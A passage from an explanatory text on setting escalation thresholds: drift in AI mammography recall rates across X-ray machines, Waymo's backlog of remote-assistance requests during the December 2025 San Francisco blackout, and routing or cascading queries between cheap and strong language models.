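The software's recall rates were much higher than in the test on past mammograms, at 11.3% of women at service 1 and 12.3% at service 2. The first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so here too the software ranked cases as well as before, but its threshold was wrong for the new data.

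In the older data, the software had already recalled more women on the Selenia Dimensions, the machine used in Aberdeen, than on the older Lorad Selenia (10.9% compared with 6.3%). But only 4,692 of the 115,973 mammograms came from the newer machine, so its higher rate added about 0.2 percentage points to the overall figure. Kelly and colleagues name the arrival of the Selenia Dimensions as one source of the drift in 2023, and the live recall rates are close to what the software had already produced on that machine. Two AI products from different companies recalled too many women on the same new machine, and the makers of both had previously worked with images from its predecessor. A hospital that replaces its Lorad Selenia units has good reason to check its threshold, whichever product it uses.

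Kelly and colleagues had expected some drift and planned a review after about two weeks. They could not yet measure how many cancers the software was missing, because confirming a cancer after a recall takes time and interval cancers can take up to three years to appear. They used the recall rate as a proxy, since it is available as soon as the software has scored the images, and set two limits. The software's recall rate should exceed the first reader's by no more than 2 percentage points, and the predicted arbitration rate should stay below 2.5 times the rate with human readers alone. They then adjusted both thresholds using the newly collected mammograms and ran the software for about four more weeks.

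| | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software recall, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First-reader recall, same weeks | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 7.0 points |
| Software recall, adjusted threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First-reader recall, same weeks | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Gap | 2.0 points | 5.3 points |

The adjustment moved both services in the right direction. Service 1 ended exactly at the 2-point limit, but a single correction was not enough for Service 2, which remained far above the limit with a gap of 5.3 points.

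### A benchmark that moves

Service 1 met the limit partly because the first reader's recall rate rose from 3.8% to 4.7%. If it had stayed at 3.8%, the gap would have been 2.9 points and the software would have failed. At service 2, the first reader's rate fell from 5.3% to 4.7%, which widened the gap, but the software would have failed at the old rate too. The first readers at service 1 examined fewer than 1,900 mammograms in each period, so the 0.9-point rise could easily be chance.

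A deeper problem with using human recall as the benchmark is that it can fall for good or bad reasons. Kelly and colleagues report that human readers had become more specific since the older data, especially at service 2, meaning they recalled fewer healthy women. Under the 2-point limit, the software then has to recall fewer women too. This is sensible if the readers have become better at recognizing harmless changes. But if they recall fewer women because they are short of time and overlook faint signs of cancer, the limit raises the software's threshold while the readers are missing more cancers. A second reader is useful mainly for catching what the first one misses, and this rule would make it less able to do so when the first reader misses more.

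The limit on arbitration has a different weakness, because its effect depends on local practice. In the older data, service 1 arbitrated only disagreements and had an arbitration rate of 3.9%, so its limit was just under 10%. With the first threshold, the software and the first reader must have disagreed about 7.5% to 15.1% of women, which may well have exceeded the limit. With the adjusted threshold, the range was 2.0% to 11.4%, so service 1 either met the limit or narrowly exceeded it. Service 2 arbitrated every recall, and its human-only arbitration rate was 12.1%, which puts its limit at about 30%. Even if the software and the first reader had never recalled the same woman, the first threshold would have sent only 17.6% of women to the panel, so the limit could not have revealed the problem at service 2, where recall rates were more than double the first reader's.

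Kelly and colleagues also found that cancer was more common among the women screened after the adjustment than among those screened before it, so some increase in recall would be correct. Over the whole trial, though, screening found cancer in 73 of the 9,266 women, or about 8 in 1,000. Even a doubling of that rate would justify a recall rate only 0.8 points higher, which is too small to account for the 5.3-point gap at service 2.

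The recall rate is a good measure of false alarms but a very poor measure of missed cancers. Suppose a service raises its threshold so far that the software misses four of the eight cancers in every 1,000 women. The lost cancers lower the recall rate by only 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice among the week-to-week swings that Kelly and colleagues saw. Using the recall rate to reset a threshold is reasonable as long as the software still ranks women correctly, because recalling the same proportion of women then catches about the same share of cancers as before. In London, the AUC confirmed that the ranking was still correct, but only after three months of follow-up.

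### Three machines in one Swiss program

In Aberdeen and London, the thresholds were too low for the new images, so the software recalled too many women. Thresholds can also be too high, so that the software recalls too few women, which is harder to notice. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran iCAD's ProFound AI on 22,673 mammograms from a screening program in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The program's six sites used machines from Siemens, Philips and GE. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100.

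The researchers first found that a single threshold of 23 gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then looked for the best threshold on each machine. The table counts a cancer as missed if routine screening found it and the software did not flag it.

| | Siemens | Philips | GE | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,764 | 5,136 | 22,673 |
| Flagged at threshold 23 | 23.5% | 5.0% | 22.7% | 18.6% |
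| Cancers missed at 23 | 2 of 62 | 12 of 33 | 2 of 20 | 16 of 115 |
| Machine's own threshold | 37 | 16 | 30 | – |
| Flagged at own threshold | 12.9% | 8.4% | 17.2% | 12.7% |
| Cancers missed at own threshold | 4 of 62 | 8 of 33 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 115 |

With one threshold for all machines, the software missed more than a third of the cancers on the Philips machine and very few on the others. Mammograms from the Philips machine had a median score of 3, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. Differences between the women did not explain the gap, which was still about 10 points on average after Blum and colleagues adjusted for age, breast density, family history and other factors. Human readers found 5.7 cancers per 1,000 women on the Philips machine, slightly more than on the Siemens machine.

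This is a medical case of shift B, and the limits used in London would not have caught it. In routine Swiss screening, at least one of the two readers noticed something suspicious in 8.2% of the Philips mammograms, so an average reader must have flagged at least 4.1%. The software flagged 5.0%, which is within 2 points of that. A limit that only caps the software's recall rate would not catch the problem on this machine, where the software missed 12 of 33 cancers. A program that relies on recall rates needs both a lower and an upper limit, applied to each machine separately, because the overall rate of 18.6% combines two machines on which the software flags too many women with one on which it flags too few.

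Separate thresholds reduced the share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and the number of missed cancers from 16 to 14. With a lower threshold for the Philips machine, the software caught four more cancers there but still missed eight. The median score for a cancer on that machine was 28, compared with about 75 on the other two, so the scores of cancers and healthy breasts overlapped much more. Lowering the threshold further would catch more cancers but also flag many more healthy women. Counting interval cancers, the software's sensitivity on the Philips machine was 77% even at the best threshold, while the human readers had reached 94%.

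Blum and colleagues suspect that the software had seen too few Philips images in training. An iCAD executive told them that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. Differences in image processing or positioning could also contribute. They conclude that a screening program may have to stop using the software on such a machine, even if the software's maker has licensed it for that machine, as in this case. Kelly and colleagues similarly expect that new thresholds can compensate for moderate drift but that large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining.

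The Swiss improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms. They had too few cancers to set some aside for testing. Screening on the Philips machine found only 33 cancers, so the true sensitivity on that machine could plausibly be between 60% and 90%. The difference in scores between machines is much better established, because it is based on thousands of mammograms.

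Separate thresholds can also mislead radiologists who see the scores. A score of 20 would be high enough for recall on the Philips machine but well below the threshold on the Siemens one, so a radiologist who reads images from both could dismiss a suspicious finding on a Philips image because its score looks low. Google's software avoids this by showing readers its recall recommendation and boxes around suspicious areas, but not the score, so changing the threshold doesn't change what the display means.

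### Who can move the threshold

A center that could set its own threshold could respond as soon as it noticed a problem, but De Vries and colleagues concluded that many centers would struggle to collect enough data or would lack the expertise. In their own study, the threshold for version 1.8 was based on 6,341 screenings that included 97 cancers, and they had to add 35 cancers from one of the upgraded units because there were too few. Aberdeen screens around 18,600 women a year and finds about 8 cancers per 1,000, so collecting 97 new cancers would take nearly eight months even if every unit were upgraded on the same day.

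A center that matched recall rates could act within weeks, as the London services did, because every mammogram counts toward the recall rate, while only a few contain cancer. But it would learn almost nothing about missed cancers. It works best to make a quick correction based on recall rates, then a slower check once enough cancer cases have accumulated.

The software's maker has the expertise to set thresholds and can compare many hospitals. For the London studies, Google chose thresholds using 10,000 past cases from each center, and Warren and colleagues write that it would do the same before any NHS center started using the software, with the center's staff agreeing to the final choice. But a maker has an interest in making its product look good, and it can lower recall rates by accepting more missed cancers. In Aberdeen, Kheiron calculated the thresholds, and university researchers evaluated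 the software on screenings whose outcomes the company could not see. That division of work seems worth keeping.

A software maker may be unable to recalibrate its product in time, even if it wants to. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (De Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, a study that used a newer version of Mia on 10,889 women at the Aberdeen service in 2023. Kheiron, Mia's maker, recommended recalibrating the software before the study started, but there was not enough time, and the approval process was another obstacle. The researchers instead used thresholds from the earlier Aberdeen data and suspended all changes to the X-ray units' hardware and software during the study.

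Mia recalled 14.6% of women in GEMINI, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study, while the human recall rate fell from 5.0% to 4.5%. The researchers suggest natural variation or an X-ray software update before the study as possible causes. The units were running version 1.10 by the time of the study. The drift was small, and the study's design limited its effect because readers quickly dismissed most unnecessary recalls. Mia flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had cleared, and senior readers checked them all again, taking no more than 30 seconds in 63% of cases. They recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. Putting off machine upgrades kept conditions steady for about seven months, but a screening service cannot do this indefinitely.

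A national program could solve the problem of too few cancers. Ten centers the size of Aberdeen's that ran the same machine and software version could collect 97 cancers in less than a month. This would help only if a threshold found at one center suits the same equipment elsewhere, which de Vries and colleagues say still needs independent confirmation. They propose a national framework with representative data for setting thresholds and quality standards. Such a program would also reveal gaps that a single center might miss. Warren and colleagues report that Siemens machines make up 16% of the NHS program's machines but supplied only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's software. The software's results on Siemens images looked weaker than those of human readers, although that comparison included only 35 cancers.

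Changing the threshold of a medical product can also require a regulator's approval. Kelly and colleagues call for new regulatory frameworks that include *predetermined change control plans*. In such a plan, a manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. Once the US Food and Drug Administration authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without a new application for each. A new threshold suits such a plan well because it leaves the model unchanged and can be tested on recorded scores.

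The London procedure already contains much of what a plan for thresholds would need, including a date for the first review, a measure available by that date, and limits on the result. The evidence from service 2 and the Swiss Philips machine suggests adding a lower limit on recall, separate limits for each machine, a second review if the first correction falls short, and a later check against confirmed cancers. Retraining the software for a machine it reads badly is a much larger change, and a regulator would need more evidence before authorizing it in advance.

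A plan of this kind covers changes that the AI company makes to its own product. In Aberdeen, the AI product had not changed, and the researchers discovered the X-ray upgrade only by looking through image files after recall had jumped. Someone therefore has to tell the AI company or the hospital's AI team whenever an X-ray unit gets new software. Since the image files record the version, the screening software could also check it and withhold its recommendation when no one has validated a threshold for that version. Two human readers would then examine the mammogram as before. NHS centers would need to keep two-reader screening available anyway, because Google's software excluded 8.7% of the women in the study by Warren and colleagues, for reasons such as breast implants or missing images. GEMINI researchers also suggest monitoring the software with realistic breast phantoms, which are artificial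 objects that imitate tissue. A center could X-ray the same phantom before and after an upgrade and compare the scores before relying on them for any woman's mammogram.

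## Waymo's requests for human confirmation in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many of Waymo's robotaxis to ask for human help at about the same time, and the people who answer them fell behind. Such a delay can affect more people than a delay in arbitrating a mammogram, because a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for an answer holds up everyone behind it.

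Waymo runs driverless taxis. When a car's software is uncertain how to proceed, it can send a question to a *remote assistance* worker. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), these workers answer specific questions but don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the software may reject their answers. Each question is an escalation from the automated tier (the car) to the human tier (the worker).

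### An afternoon without traffic lights

Smart Cities Dive reports that the outage began at 1:09 p.m., according to the utility PG&E. A substation fire caused the outage, which left about 130,000 customers without power at its peak two hours later. It affected nearly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker before they go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout, but the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, and a backlog formed.

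Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), one of the two state agencies that issue robotaxi permits. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for human confirmation rose far above normal and answers slowed. Cars that had sent requests stayed where they were until someone replied, some at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed it in most of the city the next day.

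The filing doesn't explain why the surge came almost four hours after the power failed. The sun set shortly before 5 p.m., so nightfall may have made dark intersections harder for the cars to judge.

Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which a car could not proceed without outside help. There were only 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis is a count of stops, not cars. Not every stop was at a dark signal, since the count includes waits caused by congestion and other drivers. Even if every stop had been at a dark signal and had ended in a crossing, less than a quarter of the 7,000 crossings would have involved a long wait.

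More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63, someone retrieved the car by hand, though Waymo says some of those cars were parked out of the way. City officials found that at least three cars had directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

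The surge also affected Waymo's phone line for police and firefighters. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers trying to clear the stuck cars called the line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold.

### Whether a threshold was at fault

Waymo has not published the rule that triggers a car's request for confirmation. The rule may compare a confidence score with a threshold, or it may trigger requests under fixed conditions, such as a dark signal at a busy junction. Waymo has not published the number of requests either. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) reports that all seven companies questioned, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their workers step in. As with the sepsis alerts in spring 2020, escalations surged without a change to the rule, and outsiders can't tell how many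 of the extra ones were necessary.

If the workers answered "go" nearly every time, the rule was too cautious for a blackout. The 96% figure is some evidence of this but not proof, because the traffic may have cleared in the meantime, or the worker's answer may have made it safe to go. Waymo notes in the filing that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the help was needed.

Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and a car without a connection can't receive an answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have sorted and assigned the requests badly. Waymo mentioned only the volume of requests in its account.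 A backlog is enough to explain the slow answers, though a weak network would have made the delays worse.

### Why the requests came together

On an ordinary day, cars ask for help for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked truck or a confusing construction site, so the total number of requests from a large fleet stays close to its average. If 4,000 cars each had a 1.5% chance of asking for help in any given minute, they would make 60 requests a minute on average, with a standard deviation of about 8, and would rarely make more than 80 in a minute.

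A blackout raises every car's chance of requesting confirmation at the same time. If that chance doubles to 3%, the average rises to 120 requests a minute. A large fleet doesn't smooth out this increase, because all the cars become less certain for the same reason. Smaller outages would not have revealed the problem. Waymo says its confirmation checks worked well in those, probably because only a few cars at a time met dark traffic signals.

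*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes how call centers plan staffing with the Erlang C formula, which gives the chance that a caller has to wait. Its inputs are the number of workers, *N*, and the workload, *A*, which is the number of calls per minute times the minutes each call takes. The formula assumes that calls arrive independently, and it works only if *A* is less than *N*.

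This example uses invented figures. Forty workers who take 30 seconds per request can together clear 80 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, the work occupies 30 workers on average, and the formula gives each request about a 1 in 18 chance of having to wait. Those that wait reach a worker after three seconds on average.

At 120 requests a minute, there is enough work for 60 workers but only 40 are available, so the queue grows by 40 cars every minute. After 15 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them waits 600/80 = 7.5 minutes before a worker looks at its request. Any car that sends a request after the third minute stands still for at least two minutes, long enough to be counted in the CPUC's statistics. If requests then fall back to 60 a minute, the workers can clear only 20 waiting requests a minute, so the backlog lasts another half hour, twice as long as the surge.

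A fleet of 829 cars could not have produced a queue like that, because a waiting car doesn't send another request and requests slow as more cars get stuck. But Waymo's staff is also limited, with about 70 remote assistance workers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. Waymo gives no separate figure for San Francisco or for the day of the blackout. If all 70 had worked on San Francisco at 30 seconds a request, one request from each of the 829 cars would have kept them busy for about six minutes.

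### Four remedies

The table applies one change at a time to the illustration, at 120 requests a minute.

| Change | Cars waiting after 15 minutes | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 7.5 minutes |
| Half as many requests | Almost none | Seconds |
| 20 more workers from the tenth minute | 400 | 3.3 minutes |
| One request in ten goes to the front | 600 | About 9 minutes for the rest |
| Cars wait at the roadside | 600 | 7.5 minutes, out of traffic |

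Waymo has mainly chosen to cut the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, and cars there treat dark signals as expected. Wang (2026) reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that Chinmay Jain, a director of product management at Waymo, told a city hearing that such cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". Waymo reasons that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and that they no longer suit its current fleet size.

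This remedy prevents the queue by letting cars cross without confirmation in cases they previously escalated. That is safe if the cars would have crossed correctly anyway, but Waymo has published no error rate for unconfirmed crossings. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections. Treating the signal as a four-way stop would be wrong there, so a car should still request confirmation. The update also helps only with blackouts, so an earthquake or a flood could cause a new surge of requests for a different reason.

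Adding staff works for any cause, but it is expensive because the extra workers are idle on a normal day. They also have to arrive early enough. In the table, 20 more workers are enough to match the incoming requests, but they arrive after 400 cars have joined the queue, so the queue stays at 400. Goodall estimates that about 19,000 remote operators could support all driving in the United States if every car were automated, assuming one request per 397 hours of driving and five minutes per request. Boston alone has about 147,000 vehicles on the road at any moment. If they all needed help at once, the 19,000 operators could serve only about one in eight.

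Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, analyze how to staff a remote support center when requests arrive in large batches. Their batches come from a single car that sends many possible scenarios to many workers, but they note that disasters produce batches too. They find that the number of workers grows in proportion to the size of the batch. They conclude that remote support is still far more efficient than a safety driver in every car, which seems right for ordinary days but gives little reassurance about a citywide blackout.

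Triage changes which requests wait but doesn't shorten the queue. Waymo told the city that it had set up a triage system. In the table, the urgent tenth of requests gets an answer almost at once and the others wait about a minute longer. The real benefit could be greater. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so answering the right car might free several behind it. He suspects that treating each car as independent makes such jams harder to clear.

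The remaining option is to make waiting less harmful. A vehicle that can't continue should end up in what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Companies told Markey's office that their cars typically reach it by pulling off to the side of the road if an answer doesn't come in time. On December 20, some of Waymo's cars waited at the intersection instead. Smith says that a system that simply pauses in an active lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably shouldn't be classified as level 4, the level at which a car needs no human to take over. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) adds that stopped cars take first responders' time away from more urgent work.

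A car that has already reached the stop line cannot always pull over. A time limit could help, with the car treating the signal as a four-way stop if no answer arrives in time. The cost rule supports something like this. Suppose a wrong decision at a dark signal is 1,000 times as bad as a 30-second stop. With no queue, asking takes 30 seconds, so the threshold is 1 − 1/1,000 = 0.999, and a car that is 99% sure should ask. If asking means standing still for eight minutes, it is 16 times as bad, the threshold drops to 0.984, and the same car should go. But cars would then take more risk because the company has too few workers. A regulator could reasonably refuse to allow that, and the company would have to take cars off the road instead.

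### The hearing and the new rules

Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, saw an "operational management failure" in the handling of simultaneous requests, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. In an interview published by the Cyprus Mail, he called the blackout "a shot across the bow" and said that regulators should demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Both favor requiring additional permits once a fleet passes a certain size, which fits the surge, since simultaneous requests increase with the number of cars.

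At a CPUC conference on January 9, Waymo's representative declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Three weeks later, the company disclosed the 1,593 stops and wrote that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking.

Waymo's tone had changed by the city's hearing on March 2, where its representatives apologized and accepted that first responders should not have to remove its cars. They still declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars in service or a date by which the company would have more capacity.

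The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Local officials can also declare an emergency zone electronically, and CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* reports that fleets must leave it within two minutes. The rules also set standards for remote workers and require more data on immobilized vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

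These rules deal with the consequences of a surge more than with its cause. The 30-second limit applies to a firefighter's call and not to a car's request for confirmation, so a company could meet it while hundreds of cars wait for answers. If those cars can't move without an answer, they may fail to leave an emergency zone in time. Senator Markey asked the federal road safety agency on March 31 to investigate remote assistance and announced a bill (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

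Waymo kept growing after the blackout. Engadget's *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego* (2026) reports that in August the CPUC allowed the company to expand to 18 California counties, after temporarily suspending its request.

### Floods in 2026

Waymo's difficulties with water began when some of its cars drove into flooded roads in Texas. In May it recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and tightened their weather limits. A car that drives confidently into deep water has handled a case wrongly without escalating it, the opposite of a car that waits at a dark signal for permission to cross.

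On November 18, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m., after reducing the number of cars on the road. The city's mayor said at least five of the cars were stranded, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat in a flooded intersection for half an hour before Waymo's staff remotely moved the car into the right lane.

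Her account is the only reported sign that remote workers were involved, and news reports of the storm mention no backlog of requests. Five cars were stranded, far fewer than in December, but Waymo's cars were on the road for less time and faced a different obstacle, so the storm provides little evidence of whether the blackout update works. It's also unclear how the staff moved the passenger's car. In February, Waymo had told Congress that some workers could prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to leave a lane, but that none had done so outside training (Reuters, *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, 2026).

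The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways as an "imminent hazard" the day before the storm, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026). The ban followed incidents involving construction sites and emergency vehicles, not slow answers to requests for help.

The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that when forecasters predicted more storms for the following week, Waymo stopped its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on Monday, November 23, before the worst weather. Pausing a whole fleet in advance reduces coverage to zero and leaves no car waiting in traffic for an answer. This is reasonable when the danger is forecast, but the substation fire came without warning, and in December Waymo suspended service almost an hour after the requests had begun to pile up.

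## Routing queries between cheap and strong language models

Waymo ran short of people to answer requests from its cars. When queries escalate to a larger language model instead, the operator can usually buy more capacity, so a surge in escalations mostly raises the bill. Operators therefore often start from a spending target, such as sending 30% of queries to the expensive model, and look for a threshold that meets it.

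### Before the answer or after it

A *cascade*, such as the one Fanconi and van der Schaar built, gets an answer from the cheap model first and then decides whether to escalate. A *router* uses only the query to choose one model, before any model has answered.

A cascade has more information than a router because it can judge the cheap model's answer, but it incurs the cost of that answer even when it discards it. Let *L* and *H* be the average costs of an answer from the cheap model and the strong model, and let *e* be the escalation rate. A cascade costs *L* + *eH* per query and a router costs (1 − *e*)*L* + *eH*, so the cascade costs *eL* more.

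In Bouchard's prices for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the cheapest of eight models costs $12.40 per million questions (*L*) and the most accurate costs $79.90 (*H*). If half of the questions go to the strong model, and they cost as much as the average question, the cascade costs $52.35 and the router $46.15. The cascade is cheaper than sending everything to the strong model only while the escalation rate *e* stays below 1 − *L*/*H*, here about 84%. If harder inputs push *e* to 90%, the cascade costs $84.31. A router never costs more than using the strong model for everything, apart from the small cost of running the router itself.

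The version of the paper presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, also includes a simple router, which beat the best cascade on four of five benchmarks. Bouchard attributes this mainly to savings on the cheap model's answers. On three of those four, the router's signal was weaker than the cascade's.

The router's score depends only on the query, so if the cheap model gets worse after an update, the scores and the escalation rate don't change to reflect it. A cascade's score might change in that case.

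### From a target share to a threshold

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained routers to choose between GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. Both models are now old, but the paper is still a clear example of how to set a threshold. For each query, the router estimates the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's, and sends the query to the strong model if this probability reaches the threshold. As with the hospital risk scores, a high score triggers escalation, so raising the threshold sends fewer queries to the strong model.

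Ong and colleagues trained the routers in LMSYS's *RouteLLM* (2024) mainly on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They had about 80,000 votes, but each pair of models accounted for less than 0.1% of them on average, so they sorted the models into ten tiers and counted the top two as strong and the third as weak. They also added about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4, which cost around $700. On public benchmarks, the routers cut costs by more than half with little loss of quality. The paper measures cost as the share of calls that go to GPT-4, because a Mixtral call costs almost nothing by comparison.

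An operator can set the threshold for sending a target share of queries to the strong model using a reference set of queries, without correct answers. For a target of 30% and a set of 1,000 queries, the router scores every query, and the 300th-highest score becomes the threshold. RouteLLM's software uses Chatbot Arena queries by default, but its developers recommend a sample of the operator's own incoming queries because the useful range of thresholds depends on both the router and the traffic.

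Published benchmark results don't show how far the share of queries sent to the stronger model will move on other traffic. To compare routers, Ong and colleagues fix a series of shares and find the threshold that produces each one. In one of their examples, a router recovered half of the quality gap between the two models with about 37% of calls going to GPT-4. Because each threshold is chosen to produce a given share, the comparison tests how well the router ranks queries. An operator who reuses a threshold set on Chatbot Arena data may get a different share on their own traffic.

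In a hypothetical example, a company's reference set is 80% chat queries and 20% coding queries. The company then uses the router in a tool for its developers, where 40% of queries are chat and 60% are coding. The distribution of router scores within each kind of query stays the same.

| Threshold | Chat queries at or above it | Coding queries at or above it | Strong-model share, reference set | Strong-model share, developer tool |
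|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45% | 90% | 54% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 6% | 46% | 14% | 30% |

An operator wanted to send 30% of queries to the strong model and chose a threshold of 0.4. On a developer tool, the same threshold sends half of the queries to the strong model. If a strong answer costs 20 cents and a weak one 1 cent, the bill for 1,000 queries rises from $67 to $105.

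Raising the threshold to 0.5 restores the 30% share by moving 200 of every 1,000 queries to the cheap model, 144 of them about coding. All 200 have scores between 0.4 and 0.5, so if the scores are calibrated, the strong model would give the better answer to 80 to 100 of them.

Setting a target share also implies a value for a better answer. An answer from the strong model costs 19 cents extra, so by the cost rule a threshold of 0.4 makes sense if a better answer is worth 19/0.4, or about 48 cents. A threshold of 0.5 implies 38 cents. The operator who raises the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 to protect the budget is in effect treating better answers as worth a fifth less, although the developers who use the tool may well value them more than the chat users did.

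### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length before answering. OpenAI said the choice depended on the type and difficulty of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests to think hard. It also said it kept training the router on signals such as users manually switching models.

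The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the router had been down for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem much less capable. He also announced changes to the router's decision boundary, which separates queries for the fast model from queries for the reasoning model. His account suggests that during the outage the fast model answered queries that should have gone to the reasoning model, as would happen if the escalation threshold were set too high. The boundary change was separate from the outage, and OpenAI did not publish where the boundary lay before or after it.

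A few days later, Altman said the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures count people instead of queries and include anyone who picked the reasoning model by hand, so they don't give the router's escalation rate. They do show how quickly a router can increase demand for the expensive tier.

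According to press reports from December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic model switching for users on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. They got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model themselves, while subscribers to more expensive plans kept the router. Without OpenAI's routing data, outsiders can't tell whether the router had begun to escalate more than OpenAI intended or whether the intended rate was too expensive or too slow for free users.

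### Frozen thresholds on familiar queries

Academic tests of cascades rarely involve drift, which makes them useful as a baseline. Bouchard randomly split each of five benchmarks into two halves, one for choosing the thresholds and one for testing them, and repeated this 50 times. Each half held about 1,000 queries, or a little over 500 for the programming benchmark. For each of 500 budgets, a search tried every threshold that would divide the tuning queries differently and kept the most accurate policy within the budget. Bouchard then ran that policy unchanged on the test half.

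The table gives the results for cascades of at most two models, averaged over all budgets. The accuracy gain is relative to the best single model that fits the same budget.

| Benchmark | Accuracy gain, points | Queries escalated | Test runs over budget | Average excess | Excess in the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 3.9 | 25% | 26% | 1.3% | 5.1% or more |
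| TriviaQA (trivia) | 5.7 | 34% | 48% | 5.1% | 17.4% or more |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 2.8 | 26% | 26% | 1.3% | 5.0% or more |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 8.2 | 43% | 41% | 1.4% | 4.3% or more |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 7.0 | 22% | 50% | 2.4% | 7.7% or more |

The accuracy gains held up on the test queries, but some of the gain came from spending more. A single model often leaves part of the budget unspent, while a cascade can mix two models to use nearly all of it. On average, the cascades' extra spending equaled 35% to 60% of the budget.

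The frozen policies also went over budget in a quarter to a half of the tests. This is expected when a threshold uses the whole budget on the tuning queries, since the test queries will cost slightly more or less by chance. Most of the excesses were small, and more tuning data generally reduced them. On MMLU, the average excess was 2.9% with 99 tuning queries and 1.3% with 999. On TriviaQA, the average excess rose from 3.4% to 5.1%, so chance alone doesn't seem to explain the overruns there.

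All of this happened without any input shift, because both halves came from the same benchmark. An operator whose bill is 5% over target therefore has little reason to suspect that the inputs have shifted. The jump from $67 to $105 in the developer-tool example is far outside this range.

A low confidence score is useful only if it marks queries that the cheap model gets wrong and the strong model gets right. Bouchard simulated scores that predicted the cheap model's own correctness with an AUC of 0.9, much better than the 0.63 to 0.80 of the real scores. He then made the scores measure difficulty shared by all the models, keeping the AUC at 0.9. The gain over escalating the same number of queries at random fell from 4.5 to 1.4 points on MMLU and from 3.9 to −1.1 points on MATH, where random escalation would have been better. If new traffic contains many queries that every model gets wrong,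 a cascade will escalate more of them, at extra cost and for little gain.

### A cascade with 150 million labels

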